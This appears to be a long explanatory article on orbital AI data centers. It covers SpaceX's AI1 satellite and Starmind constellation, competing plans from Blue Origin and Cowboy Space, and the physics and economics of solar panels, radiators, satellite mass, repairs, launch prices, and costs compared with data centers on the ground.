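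Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* describes a design that can take processors from different manufacturers. SpaceX would therefore not have to wait for Terafab, and could put newer chips in later satellites without redesigning the rest of the craft.

SpaceX gives AI1's efficiency as 70 kilowatts per ton, below the 100 in Musk's calculation and the "over 100" in the prospectus. At 70, launching a million tons a year would add 70 gigawatts. Reaching 100 gigawatts would take about 1.4 million tons, or more than 14,000 Starship flights carrying 100 tons each. SpaceX does not say whether the 70 refers to average or peak power. If it means peak, the satellite weighs about 2.1 tons and delivers 56 kilowatts per ton on average. AI1 is a first version and later ones may do better, but SpaceX has yet to present a design that reaches 100 kilowatts per ton.

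TechSpot gives the planned height as 600 kilometers, which doesn't match the March filing either. It is within the range SpaceX applied for but below every group in the sample layout. SpaceX had told the FCC that the layout was only representative and that it would build different versions of the satellite for different orbits.

A million AI1 satellites would supply 120 gigawatts, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026). At Musk's rate of 100 gigawatts a year, SpaceX would launch every satellite in its FCC request in about 14 months. Its prospectus accordingly refers to "potentially millions of satellites".

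### The Texas factory and the moving dates

SpaceX named the constellation Starmind in June and gave it a website in July, according to Notebookcheck. The planned factory in Bastrop, Texas, is called the Gigasat Factory. SpaceX already makes 70 Starlink satellites a week, or more than 3,600 a year, so making thousands of satellites there would be normal for the company. But 100 gigawatts a year would take about 830,000 AI1 satellites, or 16,000 a week.

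On its website, SpaceX gives late 2027 as the earliest start for the factory's satellites. The prospectus gives a later date for deployment, "as early as 2028". Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* described a similar gap in June, citing a Reuters report that SpaceX was telling investors privately that it hoped to launch a test by the end of 2027. The dates are consistent if the factory starts up in late 2027 and regular launches follow in 2028. Otherwise, the prospectus deserves more weight because investors can sue over it.

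Musk's forecasts leave very little time after that. In January he wrote on X that launches of AI satellites would probably reach 100 gigawatts a year within three to four years, according to gmt8press' *Musk said that the number of AI satellites launched into space* (2026). That means 2029 or early 2030, at most about two years after the first satellites leave the factory. For orbit to be the cheapest option by February 2029, SpaceX would have to undercut data centers on the ground within about 14 months of its first launch, even if that launch came in late 2027.

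In his January post, Musk wrote that 100 terawatts a year was more than ten years away and would require making satellites on the Moon and launching them into space electromagnetically. In the February statement, he thought 1 terawatt a year was possible from Earth. SpaceX's later prospectus linked even "terawatt-scale" growth to a presence on the Moon.

### Blue Origin and Cowboy Space

Two competitors have published plans for constellations that are large but far smaller than SpaceX's. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has asked the FCC for permission to launch 51,600 satellites under the name Project Sunrise. Cowboy Space, a start-up, plans 20,000 orbital data centers. The table's power column shows what each constellation would supply if all its satellites matched AI1's average of 120 kilowatts. These figures are meant for comparing sizes and don't come from the two rivals.

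| Constellation | Satellites | Power at 120 kW each | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmind (SpaceX) | up to 1,000,000 | 120 GW | first satellites late 2027 or 2028 |
| Project Sunrise (Blue Origin) | 51,600 | 6.2 GW | Bezos expects gigawatt-scale data centers in space within 10 to 20 years |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | 2.4 GW | first flight of its rocket in late 2028 |

Blue Origin had already joined the dispute over SpaceX's application. It accepted that several operators could share low orbits, but asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's license that it gave no right to any particular orbits. SpaceX replied that it had never claimed such a right. The request makes sense for a company with a large constellation of its own to place. Bezos's forecast also has a much longer timeline than Musk's, although a gigawatt is only a hundredth of what Musk wants to launch each year.

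Cowboy Space also intends to build its own rocket, Big Iron, and released the first images of it in October. *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) gives its height as 86 meters and its planned debut as late 2028. A rocket is expensive for a start-up to develop, but there are few alternatives. SpaceX has carried more than 80 percent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, so a company that buys launches will often be paying a competitor, as Starcloud did when it launched its first satellite on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

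Cowboy Space's late-2028 date leaves little room for delays. SpaceX has far more money and experience, and it was still testing Starship three years after the rocket first flew in 2023. Big Iron may be easier to build, but a first flight is usually a test. Cowboy Space would then have to launch about 4,000 data centers a year to get 20,000 into orbit before the early ones wore out, assuming each lasted five years.

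## Power, heat and weight: what the engineering studies of 2026 found

All of these plans depend on how much a satellite weighs per kilowatt of computing power. Musk's arithmetic implies 10 kilograms. Solar panels and radiators account for much of the weight, and basic physics is enough to estimate how big they have to be. One example is a satellite with 175 kilowatts of computing power, somewhat more than AI1's peak of 150.

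### Nearly a thousand square meters of solar panels

At 30 percent efficiency, a square meter of solar cells in orbit turns 1,361 watts of sunlight into 408 watts of electricity, so the chips alone would need 429 square meters of panels.

A real satellite needs far more. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculated the losses for a design with 1 megawatt of computing power. Turyshev works at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for Isaacman's own agency. For the 175-kilowatt satellite, the same assumptions work out as follows:

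1. Pumps, radios, steering and other equipment use a quarter as much power as the chips, which brings the total to 219 kilowatts.
2. Converters and wiring lose 8 percent, so the panels have to supply 238 kilowatts.
3. The panels get sunlight 95 percent of the time and must store energy for the rest, which takes 252 kilowatts.
4. Radiation wears the cells down to 85 percent of their original output by the end of the mission, so they have to start at 296 kilowatts.
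5. Gaps between cells, heat and imperfect aim reduce the output to 300 watts per square meter. Dividing 296 kilowatts by that gives 987 square meters.

This is more than twice the ideal area. For comparison, the International Space Station has 2,250 square meters of solar panels, according to *Rings in the Sky* (2026), a paper on how orbital data centers would affect astronomy.

SpaceX's figures for AI1 are fairly consistent with these findings. Quartz reported that the satellite's panels would produce 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, which implies an area of 600 square meters. The panels would convert about 18 percent of the sunlight that hits them, which is typical of silicon cells. These are cheaper than cells that convert 30 percent. The 150 kilowatts exactly equals AI1's average computing load plus Turyshev's additional 25 percent. If the chips alone drew their peak of 150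 kilowatts, the panels couldn't power the rest of the satellite too, so it would presumably draw on a battery during bursts. SpaceX has since told the FCC to expect about 800 square meters per satellite, including the radiators and the body.

Cowboy Space's satellites would be much bigger than AI1. *Rings in the Sky* infers about 4,800 square meters of panels per satellite from a sketch the company sent the FCC. By Turyshev's ratio, those panels would run roughly 850 kilowatts of chips. The company's 20,000 satellites would then supply about 17 gigawatts, seven times as much as the same number of AI1-sized satellites.

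Starcloud's founders were right that a panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces over five times as much energy as one on the ground. A square meter of 30-percent-efficient cells yields about 3,400 kilowatt-hours a year in orbit and about 630 at a typical US solar farm, a ratio of 5.4. The ratio falls to about 5 if the cells in orbit lose 15 percent of their output over the mission while those on the ground lose almost none.

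The advantage shrinks outside the dawn-dusk orbit. Half of the satellites in SpaceX's sample layout could spend 35 minutes of every 100 in the Earth's shadow. To keep its chips running in shadow, the example satellite would need about 1,490 square meters of panels, roughly 50% more than in the dawn-dusk orbit. It would also need about 0.8 to 1.3 tons of batteries, based on the battery figures in Turyshev's study. SpaceX could avoid the extra weight by letting the chips idle in the dark, but the chips it launched would then sit unused for about a third of the time.

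### Space is cold, but it doesn't cool the chips

Computers are hard to cool in orbit, even though space is cold, because there is no air to carry the heat away. An H100 chip drawing 700 watts in a package 10 centimeters square, radiating from only one face, would have to reach about 800°C before it shed heat as fast as it produced it, and it would fail well below that temperature.

The solution is to spread the heat over a much larger surface. The power a surface radiates is

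P = εσAT⁴,

where A is its area and T its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. At 60°C and an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter sheds about 630 watts.

The laser beams carry away only a tiny part of the satellite's energy, so the radiator has to shed nearly all of the chips' 175 kilowatts. A flat panel that radiates 630 watts per square meter from each face would need an area of 175,000 ÷ (2 × 630), or about 140 square meters.

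The cold of space helps a little. In a room at 20°C, the walls would radiate about 380 watts back at each square meter of the panel, while in deep space almost nothing comes back. But a computer in a room also has air around it, and a fan can use that air to carry away a lot of heat with very little metal.

*Space-CIM* (2026), a paper by engineers at Iowa State University, simulated what happens when the radiator is too small. The GPU and the memory chips beside it developed severe hot spots, which forced the GPU to slow down. The paper proposes a different kind of chip that computes inside its memory.

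### A hotter radiator can be smaller

The 140 square meters is a minimum because the radiator also has to shed heat from the pumps and other equipment, and it absorbs heat from the Earth and from sunlight the Earth reflects. Direct sunlight would heat it even more, so it has to stay edge-on to the Sun. *AI Infrastructure in Space* adds that solar arrays and antennas can block the radiator's view of space.

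Turyshev allows for 25 percent more heat from other equipment, a 15 percent loss from a partly blocked view, and 150 watts of absorbed heat per square meter. The table applies all three to the example satellite, with both faces radiating.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² of each face | Panel area, ideal | Panel area with Turyshev's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 377 W | 232 m² | 642 m² |
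| 35°C | 460 W | 190 m² | 454 m² |
| 60°C | 629 W | 139 m² | 285 m² |
| 77°C | 766 W | 114 m² | 218 m² |
| 97°C | 956 W | 91 m² | 165 m² |

At 60°C, the losses double the required radiator area. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so going from 60°C to 97°C, an 11 percent increase in kelvins, cuts the ideal area by a third.

The chip limits how hot designers can run the radiator. Heat flows only from hotter to colder things, so the chip must be hotter than the coolant, and the coolant hotter than the radiator. Stephen Gaalema, Samuel Indyk and Clinton Staley of the University of Austin estimate in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* that with ordinary liquid cooling, coolant at 60°C would put a top Nvidia chip at about 105°C, the point at which it has to slow down. Turyshev's main case has the radiator at 77°C.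 Turyshev acknowledges that this is already high before accounting for the rise in temperature from radiator to chip. If the Austin estimate is right, it is too high for today's chips and cooling.

Musk wrote on X in January that GPUs are designed to operate at 370 kelvins, or 97°C. Van Berkel uses that as the radiator's temperature, leaves out emissivity, absorbed heat and the path from chip to radiator, and concludes that cooling 100 kilowatts passively looks plausible. But a chip cooled by a 97°C radiator would run hotter than 97°C. Quartz reports that AI1 has a liquid radiator with backup pumping loops, so SpaceX evidently doesn't plan to rely on passive cooling.

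AI1's radiator covers 110 square meters, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Unveiled Their First ‘AI Satellite’* (2026). It would have to shed the 150 kilowatts that the solar panels produce. With both faces radiating and no losses, it would settle at about 67°C. With Turyshev's allowances for a partly blocked view and absorbed heat, it would reach about 99°C. A well-placed radiator could come closer to the lower figure, so the design isn't impossible. But even 67°C is above the Austin team's limit for ordinary liquid cooling, so SpaceX would need either chips that tolerate more heat or a better way to move heat from the chips to the radiator.

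### Turyshev's 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt

Turyshev's study sets out conditions that an orbital data center must meet to compete with one on the ground. It has to be light enough for its power, move enough data to and from Earth, and last long enough to deliver the computing its owner paid for. Failing any one of them is enough to sink the business. The first condition comes down to a sum:

mass per kilowatt = solar panels + batteries + radiators + everything else.

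Turyshev assumes that the solar panels produce 100 watts per kilogram, within the range of 30 to 165 in a NASA survey of spacecraft. He assumes that the radiators weigh 5 kilograms per square meter, including pipes and protection against punctures. *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (2026), a proposal for computers in orbit around Mars, uses 5 to 10 kilograms per square meter for the radiator and the equipment that brings heat to it, so Turyshev's figure is at the low end of that range.

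These assumptions give 16.9 kilograms of solar panels and 12.5 kilograms of radiators for each kilowatt of computing power, or 29.4 kilograms together. Everything else adds 5 to 30 kilograms. The range is wide because so little is known about such satellites. For a 100-kilowatt satellite, Turyshev allows 300 to 2,000 kilograms just for packaging the computers and moving heat away from them. The total is 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. A reference fleet of twenty 100-kilowatt satellites, plus four more to handle data traffic with the ground, comes to about 49 kilograms per kilowatt.

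Some details of Turyshev's estimate are open to question, but the corrections nearly cancel out. The formula counts each square meter of radiator once, so if both faces of a panel radiate, the panels could be half the size and perhaps half the weight. Turyshev includes no batteries, reasoning that a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers has practically no shadow, but batteries for the seasonal shadow passes of up to about 20 minutes would add 2.5 to 4.3 kilograms per kilowatt. Lowering the radiator's temperature to 60°C would also make it 30 percent larger.

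| Design | Mass per kilowatt | Mass of the 175 kW satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's arithmetic | 10 kg | 1.75 tons |
| AI1, at SpaceX's 70 kW per ton | 14 kg | 2.5 tons |
| Turyshev, solar panels and radiators only, without losses | 23 kg | 4 tons |
| Turyshev, complete satellite | 34–59 kg | 6–10.3 tons |

Musk's figure for a complete satellite, 10 kilograms per kilowatt, is less than half of what Turyshev calculates for panels and radiators alone under ideal conditions. That doesn't make it physically impossible, because physics determines how much area the satellite needs, but the weight of each square meter depends on engineering. Turyshev uses the weights of existing or nearly ready hardware. With the lightest solar panels and radiators in Turyshev's ranges, and only 5 kilograms per kilowatt for everything else, the total is about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. To reach 10, SpaceX would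 need hardware lighter than anything in those ranges.

AI1's published numbers lead to the same conclusion. At SpaceX's 70 kilowatts per ton, the satellite weighs at most 2.1 tons. By Turyshev's figures, its solar panels would weigh 1.5 tons and its radiator 0.55, leaving almost nothing for a rack of chips, engines, lasers or structure. The panels would have to be much lighter. The Austin team's rough guess, made from outside the company, is that the panels on SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite produce only about 50 watts per kilogram. If that is close, AI1 can't use the same panels, because 150 kilowatts of them would weigh 3 tons.

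Much lighter designs exist on paper. The tethered chain proposed by Bargatin and colleagues would weigh 5 kilograms per kilowatt, half of Musk's figure. Its solar panels are films less than a tenth of a millimeter thick. They would turn only about 10 percent of sunlight into electricity but produce roughly 1,000 watts per kilogram, ten times Turyshev's assumption. Its radiators would weigh about 0.8 kilograms per square meter. Most of the difference between the optimists' estimates and Turyshev's comes from such assumptions about thin materials, which a company could test by flying the materials for a few years.

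### Parts that nobody can repair

Some of the satellites will fail before they wear out, and replacing them adds to the total weight launched. Turyshev's first study assumes that the operator leaves broken equipment where it is and launches replacements.

If λ is the rate at which satellites fail for good and T is the planned lifetime, each unit of computing actually delivered costs more by a factor of

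λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT)).

With a failure rate of 10 percent a year and a five-year life, a fleet delivers 79 percent of the computing it would if nothing broke, and the factor is 1.27. At 20 percent a year, it delivers 63 percent and the factor is 1.58. Turyshev also calculates a case in which chips on the ground get 20 percent more efficient each year while those in orbit stay the same. Measured against the newest chips, the factor for the fleet with 10 percent annual failures is then 1.93. These failure rates are illustrative, since nobody has run a fleet like this.

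At a failure rate of 10 percent, a six-month wait for replacements adds another 5 percent to the cost. Keeping spare satellites in orbit shortens the interruption but raises launch and construction costs in proportion. Turyshev doesn't specify how many spares to keep, but one for every ten working satellites would raise the reference fleet's mass from 49 to about 54 kilograms per kilowatt.

When satellites are smaller, each failure disables a smaller share of the fleet. But every satellite needs its own engines, steering and radios, so a fleet of small ones weighs more in total. Small satellites also offer little protection against a fault they all share, such as a bad software update.

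Radiators are a particular worry because they are large and full of liquid. The chance that one survives a mission without a puncture falls exponentially with its area. If a 200-square-meter radiator had a 90 percent chance of lasting five years intact, the 2,500 square meters that Turyshev calculates for 1 megawatt would have only a 27 percent chance. Engineers therefore have to divide a large radiator into sections with valves between them, so that one hole doesn't drain the whole system. The valves and extra pipes add weight.

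Turyshev calculated in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (August 2026) that a 25-kilogram computing module drawing 5 kilowatts would heat up by 0.4°C a second if it lost its coolant. With a margin of 25°C, it would overheat in about a minute. Moving its work to another satellite could take too long to save the chips, so the hardware has to cut the power by itself within seconds.

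The August study then considers what repairs would require. The design has ten working satellites of 100 kilowatts each, one in reserve, and 200 computing modules that robots can replace. The robots, spare parts and reserve satellite raise the weight to 50–75 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev expects around 70 repairs per megawatt per year for parts that fail or wear out. Planned upgrades would add well over 300 jobs, mostly to install newer equipment, so the robots would do more than one job a day. At 70 repairs per megawatt, the 175-kilowatt satellite would need about a dozen a year. Without robots, its operator would have to work around each fault or lose some capacity.

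Turyshev's case for repair robots depends on how heavy the satellites are. Replacing whole 5-ton satellites every four years would mean launching 12.5 tons per megawatt each year. Replacing only the computing modules would take 1.25 tons, or about 6.6 tons with the other parts and supplies that the full repair service needs. But if AI1 really weighs 14 kilograms per kilowatt, SpaceX could replace every satellite after five years by launching only about 2.9 tons per megawatt each year, and wouldn't need a repair service.

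### Solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel

Gaalema and colleagues in Austin think they can reach 9 kilograms per kilowatt by combining the solar array, computers and radiator into one panel about 6 millimeters thick. Most designs give each of these its own structure and connect them with cables and coolant pipes.

Each panel is 1.7 meters on a side and powers 1 kilowatt of chips. Solar cells cover the front, which faces the Sun. A 4-millimeter gap behind them, open to the vacuum, keeps most of their heat away from the chips. The back is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed box holding a little water. The water boils where the chips touch the box, spreads out as vapor, condenses on the cooler parts and soaks back through a wick. This carries heat up to about a meter without a pump, so the whole back of the panel can radiate it.

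A complete satellite would be a sheet of about 16,000 panels, 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. It would launch rolled up around a hub in a single Starship, and gas-filled tubes would unroll it in orbit. Gaalema and colleagues calculate that it would weigh about 150 tons and support 16 megawatts of computing, or 112 kilowatts per ton. At that rate, the 175-kilowatt example would weigh about 1.6 tons.

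The team says the solar cells produce 506 watts per kilogram, more than five times as much as existing arrays. That comparison favors the design because the figure excludes the weight of the radiator, which supports the cells. The cells weigh about 0.5 kilograms per square meter and the radiator 2.4. The whole panel, including its cooling and computers, produces about 115 watts per kilogram. That is still impressive, since the International Space Station solar array that the team uses for comparison produces about 60 and includes neither cooling nor computers.

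The radiator is as big as the solar array, so it can stay at about 35°C and the chips at around 40°C. Cooler chips leak less current and can run at a lower voltage. The team estimates that they use 0.204 joules for each token a model produces, compared with 0.274 for chips cooled by liquid at 60°C. A hot radiator saves weight, but the chips need about a third more energy for the same work, and the satellite needs more solar panels to supply it. The cool radiator saves only about 4 percent of the energy compared with liquid at 45°C, which the team takes as normal on the ground.

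The team extrapolated all its estimates for other temperatures from a single published data point, for Nvidia's Rubin chip at 45°C, and says they need testing. The design requires custom chips, thinned to save weight, but the team leaves out the cost of developing them. A single panel's one kilowatt is not enough to run a large model, so the team spreads its biggest example over 512 panels joined by copper links. It has not yet worked out how a flexible sheet more than 2 kilometers long would twist and vibrate, which it calls the greatest structural risk.

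The thin solar cells, which combine silicon with a newer material called perovskite, haven't yet qualified for five years in orbit. The chips might not last that long either. The satellite would fly at 1,000 kilometers, and the shield above the chips is 3 millimeters of plastic, with about a tenth of the mass per square meter of the aluminum that Google assumed. For shielding of a few millimeters of aluminum, Turyshev gives a five-year dose of around 5,000 rad at 600 kilometers and 12,000 to 20,000 rad at 1,200 kilometers. The memory in Google's test began to falter at 2,000 rad. The team concedes that the shield may be marginal but says it could be thicker without adding much weight.

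The Austin team's most optimistic weight estimate is for the computing hardware. The team puts the chips, wiring, shielding and heat spreader at about 0.7 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev's replaceable modules weigh 4 to 7 kilograms per kilowatt, although that includes the cases and connectors that robots need. If the Austin team's hardware weighed 4 kilograms per kilowatt, the whole satellite would weigh about 12 kilograms per kilowatt, more than Musk's calculation allows.

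## What computing in orbit would cost, and which work suits it

An operator pays to build and launch every kilogram of a satellite, so the cost of computing in orbit depends largely on mass per kilowatt. Costs on the ground show how much the free sunlight Isaacman cites could save.

### Electricity is about 7 percent of the bill

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has modeled a typical American data center with 1 gigawatt of computing power. It costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the chips and the building, whose cost the model spreads over their working lives. The model's inputs give the electricity bill:

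1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 71% average use × 1.14 for cooling and other overhead × 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour = about $590 million.

That is 7 percent of the total. If electricity were free and nothing else changed, a dollar's worth of computing would cost 93 cents.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of building a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt. Most of that, $30 billion, is for computer hardware, and the other $14 billion is for the building, power equipment, cooling and land. An orbital data center would need much the same chips. Its owner could save the $14 billion and the cost of electricity, but would have to buy satellites and rocket launches instead.

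Starcloud's founders assumed that computer hardware would cost the same in orbit as on the ground and left it out of their totals, which made electricity look like the deciding cost. Their 40-megawatt cluster would use $140 million of electricity in ten years. At Epoch's prices, its hardware would cost about $1.2 billion, and the owner would probably have to replace it at least once in that time.

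How long the chips last affects the annual cost more than electricity does. In Epoch's model, that cost rises to about $13 billion if the computer equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. If conditions in orbit shortened the chips' life to three years, the added cost would be more than seven times the savings on electricity.

Electricity in orbit wouldn't be free either, because someone has to buy the panels. In *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, Gaalema and colleagues roughly estimate that solar cells like those on a Starlink V3 satellite cost $10 to $30 a watt now and could fall to between $5 and $20. In five years of constant sunlight, a 1-kilowatt panel produces 43,800 kilowatt-hours. Excluding launch, each kilowatt-hour costs 11 cents at $5 a watt and 68 cents at $30 a watt, both more than the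 8.34 cents Epoch uses for grid electricity.

### Launch prices in late 2026

SpaceX's 2026 price list offers a Falcon 9 for $74 million, according to New Space Economy. The rocket can lift up to 22,000 kilograms to low orbit if SpaceX discards the booster, so a full load costs about $3,360 a kilogram. Customers who book space on a shared flight pay $7,000 a kilogram this year, up from $5,000 in 2019, and will pay $7,500 in 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026).

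Competition isn't lowering launch prices yet. On 9 November Rocket Lab raised the base price of its Neutron rocket from $55 million to $70 million. Neutron has never flown, and its first 16 flights are sold out.

SpaceX has not published a price for Starship, but Voyager Technologies, which is developing a space station called Starlab, has disclosed that it will pay $90 million for one launch. Okafor (2026) divides that by 150 tons to get $600 a kilogram. Dividing by the 100 tons that SpaceX designed the current version to carry gives $900 a kilogram.

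Musk told an investment conference in New York in November that full reuse should eventually bring launch costs below $100 a kilogram, according to Life.ru's *Маск назвал стоимость доставки груза на орбиту в будущем* (2026). In the Suncatcher paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a launch could cost SpaceX $60 a kilogram or less if it used each Starship part ten times. But customers would pay nearly $250 if SpaceX's profit margin were 75 percent, the highest estimate they found. SpaceX could launch its own data centers at cost, while Starcloud and others that buy launches would pay the full price.

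Starship has made progress toward reuse this autumn. It first reached orbit on 28 September, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. SpaceX cut the mission short because an engine shut down early during ascent, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). The 15th flight took off on 13 November with another 26 satellites. The next day the spacecraft returned to Texas, where the launch tower's arms caught it. This was the first catch of a Starship returning from orbit, according to PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026).

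SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster on the same flight but lost it. PBS News reports that the booster exploded shortly after liftoff, while *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026) describes a controlled splashdown in the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX has caught three boosters of an earlier version and reused two of them, but it has not yet recovered one of the current version.

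The catch showed that the upper stage can survive re-entry and land where SpaceX wants it. Cheap launches also depend on flying the same vehicle again soon, with few repairs and a full load. If a Starlink V3 satellite weighs the 2 tons van Berkel lists, the 26 on each flight weighed 52 tons, about half of what SpaceX designed Starship to carry.

### The launch bill for one kilowatt

The launch cost per kilowatt of computing power is the launch price per kilogram times the mass per kilowatt. The table uses Falcon 9's current price and the $200 a kilogram that Google's team thinks possible by about 2035. For mass, it uses the 10 kilograms per kilowatt that Musk's arithmetic implies and the 40 that Turyshev uses to calculate costs.

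| Launch price | At 10 kg per kilowatt | At 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $3,360 per kg | $33,600 | $134,400 |
| $200 per kg | $2,000 | $8,000 |

Epoch's figures for a data center on the ground come to $30,000 per kilowatt for computer hardware, $14,000 for the building and everything else in it, and about $2,950 for five years of electricity. At Falcon 9's price, launching even the lightest satellite costs more than the chips inside it. With a cheap rocket, launching a light satellite costs less than the electricity it replaces, but launching one that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt costs nearly three times as much as the electricity.

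SpaceX's AI1 is between these extremes, at 14 kilograms per kilowatt. At Voyager's price of $900 a kilogram, launching it would cost $12,600 per kilowatt, nearly as much as the building and its equipment cost on the ground. That doesn't include the cost of making the satellite.

### Why the break-even prices differ

Van Berkel's July 2026 paper uses the most favorable combination in the table, 10 kilograms per kilowatt and $200 a kilogram. At those figures, launching 1 gigawatt would cost $2 billion, which van Berkel calls modest next to the $35–60 billion cost of building a data center on the ground. Van Berkel takes the mass figure directly from Musk and leaves out the cost of building the satellites.

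The paper compares orbit with the ground but gives no cost per unit of computing, such as tokens per dollar. That cost can be estimated roughly from Epoch's model. At $8.5 million per megawatt per year, the 17-day training run described earlier, on 7 megawatts of chips, would cost about $2.8 million on the ground, or 46 cents per billion billion operations. On van Berkel's assumptions, paying off the launch over the life of the chips would cost about $480 million a year per gigawatt, less than the $590 million of electricity it replaces. Computing in orbit would therefore cost about the same as on the ground if the satellites cost no more per year than the building and its equipment. This applies only to work that runs as well in orbit as on the ground.

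Two of the three papers calculate a break-even launch price, but Van Berkel's doesn't. Turyshev's first study estimates that housing, powering and cooling chips on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. Dividing by 40 kilograms per kilowatt gives a break-even cost of $250 to $1,000 a kilogram for the satellite and its launch combined. Falcon 9's price for the launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that.

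Google's figure of $200 a kilogram comes from a narrower comparison, between the cost of launching a satellite and what US data centers spend on power. At that price, launching a satellite like Starlink's second version would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt on power each year, so the two costs would be roughly equal. Launching heavier satellites could cost up to $7,500 per kilowatt per year. The comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite itself, and the team cautions that it isn't a full economic analysis.

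The three results are easier to compare using the same budget. A building and its equipment cost $14,000 per kilowatt, or about $1,820 a year at the rate Epoch uses to spread construction costs. Electricity adds $590, for a total of $2,410 a year. A satellite wears out sooner than a building, and if it lasts as long as the chips, its owner has to pay off 24 percent of its cost each year. At that rate, $2,410 a year covers about $10,000 per kilowatt for the satellite and its launch.

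| Paper | Mass per kilowatt | Launch price in the paper | What the paper's price has to cover | Launch plus satellite on a $10,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Berkel | 10 kg | $200 per kg (assumed) | launch | $1,000 per kg |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | about 20 kg, if satellites last five years | $200 per kg | launch, compared with electricity | $500 per kg |
| Turyshev | 40 kg | $250–1,000 per kg | launch and satellite, compared with building, power and cooling equipment | $250 per kg |

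When the budget is the same, the break-even price depends only on the satellite's weight. The lighter designs allow more spending per kilogram, but they would probably also cost more per kilogram to build, since they need thin solar cells and other parts that no company mass-produces yet.

SpaceX may need a lower price for orbit than its rivals do because it builds so cheaply on the ground. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's first two Colossus II clusters cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure must exclude the chips, which cost about ten times as much. With buildings that cheap, the combined budget for satellite and launch falls to about $3,900 per kilowatt, or $280 per kilogram for AI1.

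### The rest of the orbital bill

The day after Isaacman spoke, the Boston Consulting Group published *Space-Based Data Centers* (Elbert, Werlé and colleagues, 2026), a comparison that includes all the major costs. It puts the cost of 1 megawatt over 20 years at $660–750 million in orbit and $230–300 million on the ground, so orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much today. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie had reached a similar figure in June in *Orbital Data Centres Cost Three Times More Than Terrestrial Alternatives* (2026).

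Launch is only about a fifth of Elbert and colleagues' total cost for computing in orbit. Even if SpaceX launched everything for free, computing in orbit would still cost about twice as much as on the ground. Their launch cost may also be too low, because they use a current price of $1,500 a kilogram, less than half of Falcon 9's.

The chips account for about half of the orbital total, or at least $330 million per megawatt, which is more than the entire cost on the ground. This is partly because a failure in orbit can force the operator to retire a whole satellite, including chips that still work. Elbert and colleagues expect launch costs to fall by two-thirds and satellites to become half as heavy within five to ten years. Computing in orbit would then cost 1.8 times as much as on the ground if 30 percent of satellites failed, or 1.5 times as much if 10 percent did. With full Starship economics,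 larger satellites and 5 percent failures, it would cost 1.1 times as much.

More expensive electricity on the ground wouldn't close the gap. In Epoch's model, grid power would have to cost about $1.90 a kilowatt-hour, nearly 23 times the current price, before the total cost of computing on the ground reached 2.5 times what it is now. The stronger argument for orbit is that a company might otherwise have to wait several years for grid power, and might pay extra to avoid that.

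Links to the ground are another cost. Turyshev considers a laser that can send 200 gigabits a second, but even with four ground stations it would average only about 26, because the satellite is within sight of a station only part of the time and clouds can block the beam. Each station might cost $5–50 million. In one example, Turyshev prices the links at $10,000 per kilowatt, which would use up the whole budget for satellite and launch. An operator could instead rent capacity on another company's network, but at the data rates in that example, renting would be cheaper only if the price were below about 1 cent a gigabyte.

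### Why training is hard to spread across satellites

Van Berkel's main result concerns the links between satellites. The paper compares 8,000 racks of chips on the ground with 8,000 satellites carrying one rack each, training a model with 1 trillion parameters. Each rack holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of 1 million tokens. All the racks must average their adjustments to the model before any can start the next batch.

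The computation takes 6 × 10¹² × 10⁶ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the useful speed van Berkel assumes, 2 × 10²¹ operations a second, the racks finish it in 3 milliseconds. The averaging involves about 12 bytes per parameter, so 12 terabytes must cross from one half of the network to the other.

On the ground, each rack has 72 links to layers of switches, which let distant racks exchange data at nearly full speed. The two halves of the data center can exchange 28,800 terabytes a second, so the transfer takes 0.4 milliseconds. A satellite has only a few lasers, each pointed at a neighbor, so messages to distant satellites hop from one satellite to the next. If the satellites form a cube with 20 on each side, 800 links connect the two halves. If each link runs at 100 gigabits a second, as Starlink's lasers do, together they carry 10 terabytes a second. The transfer then takes 1.2 seconds, 400 times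 as long as the computation, and the chips sit idle during it. In a flat formation, the transfer takes over 5 seconds.

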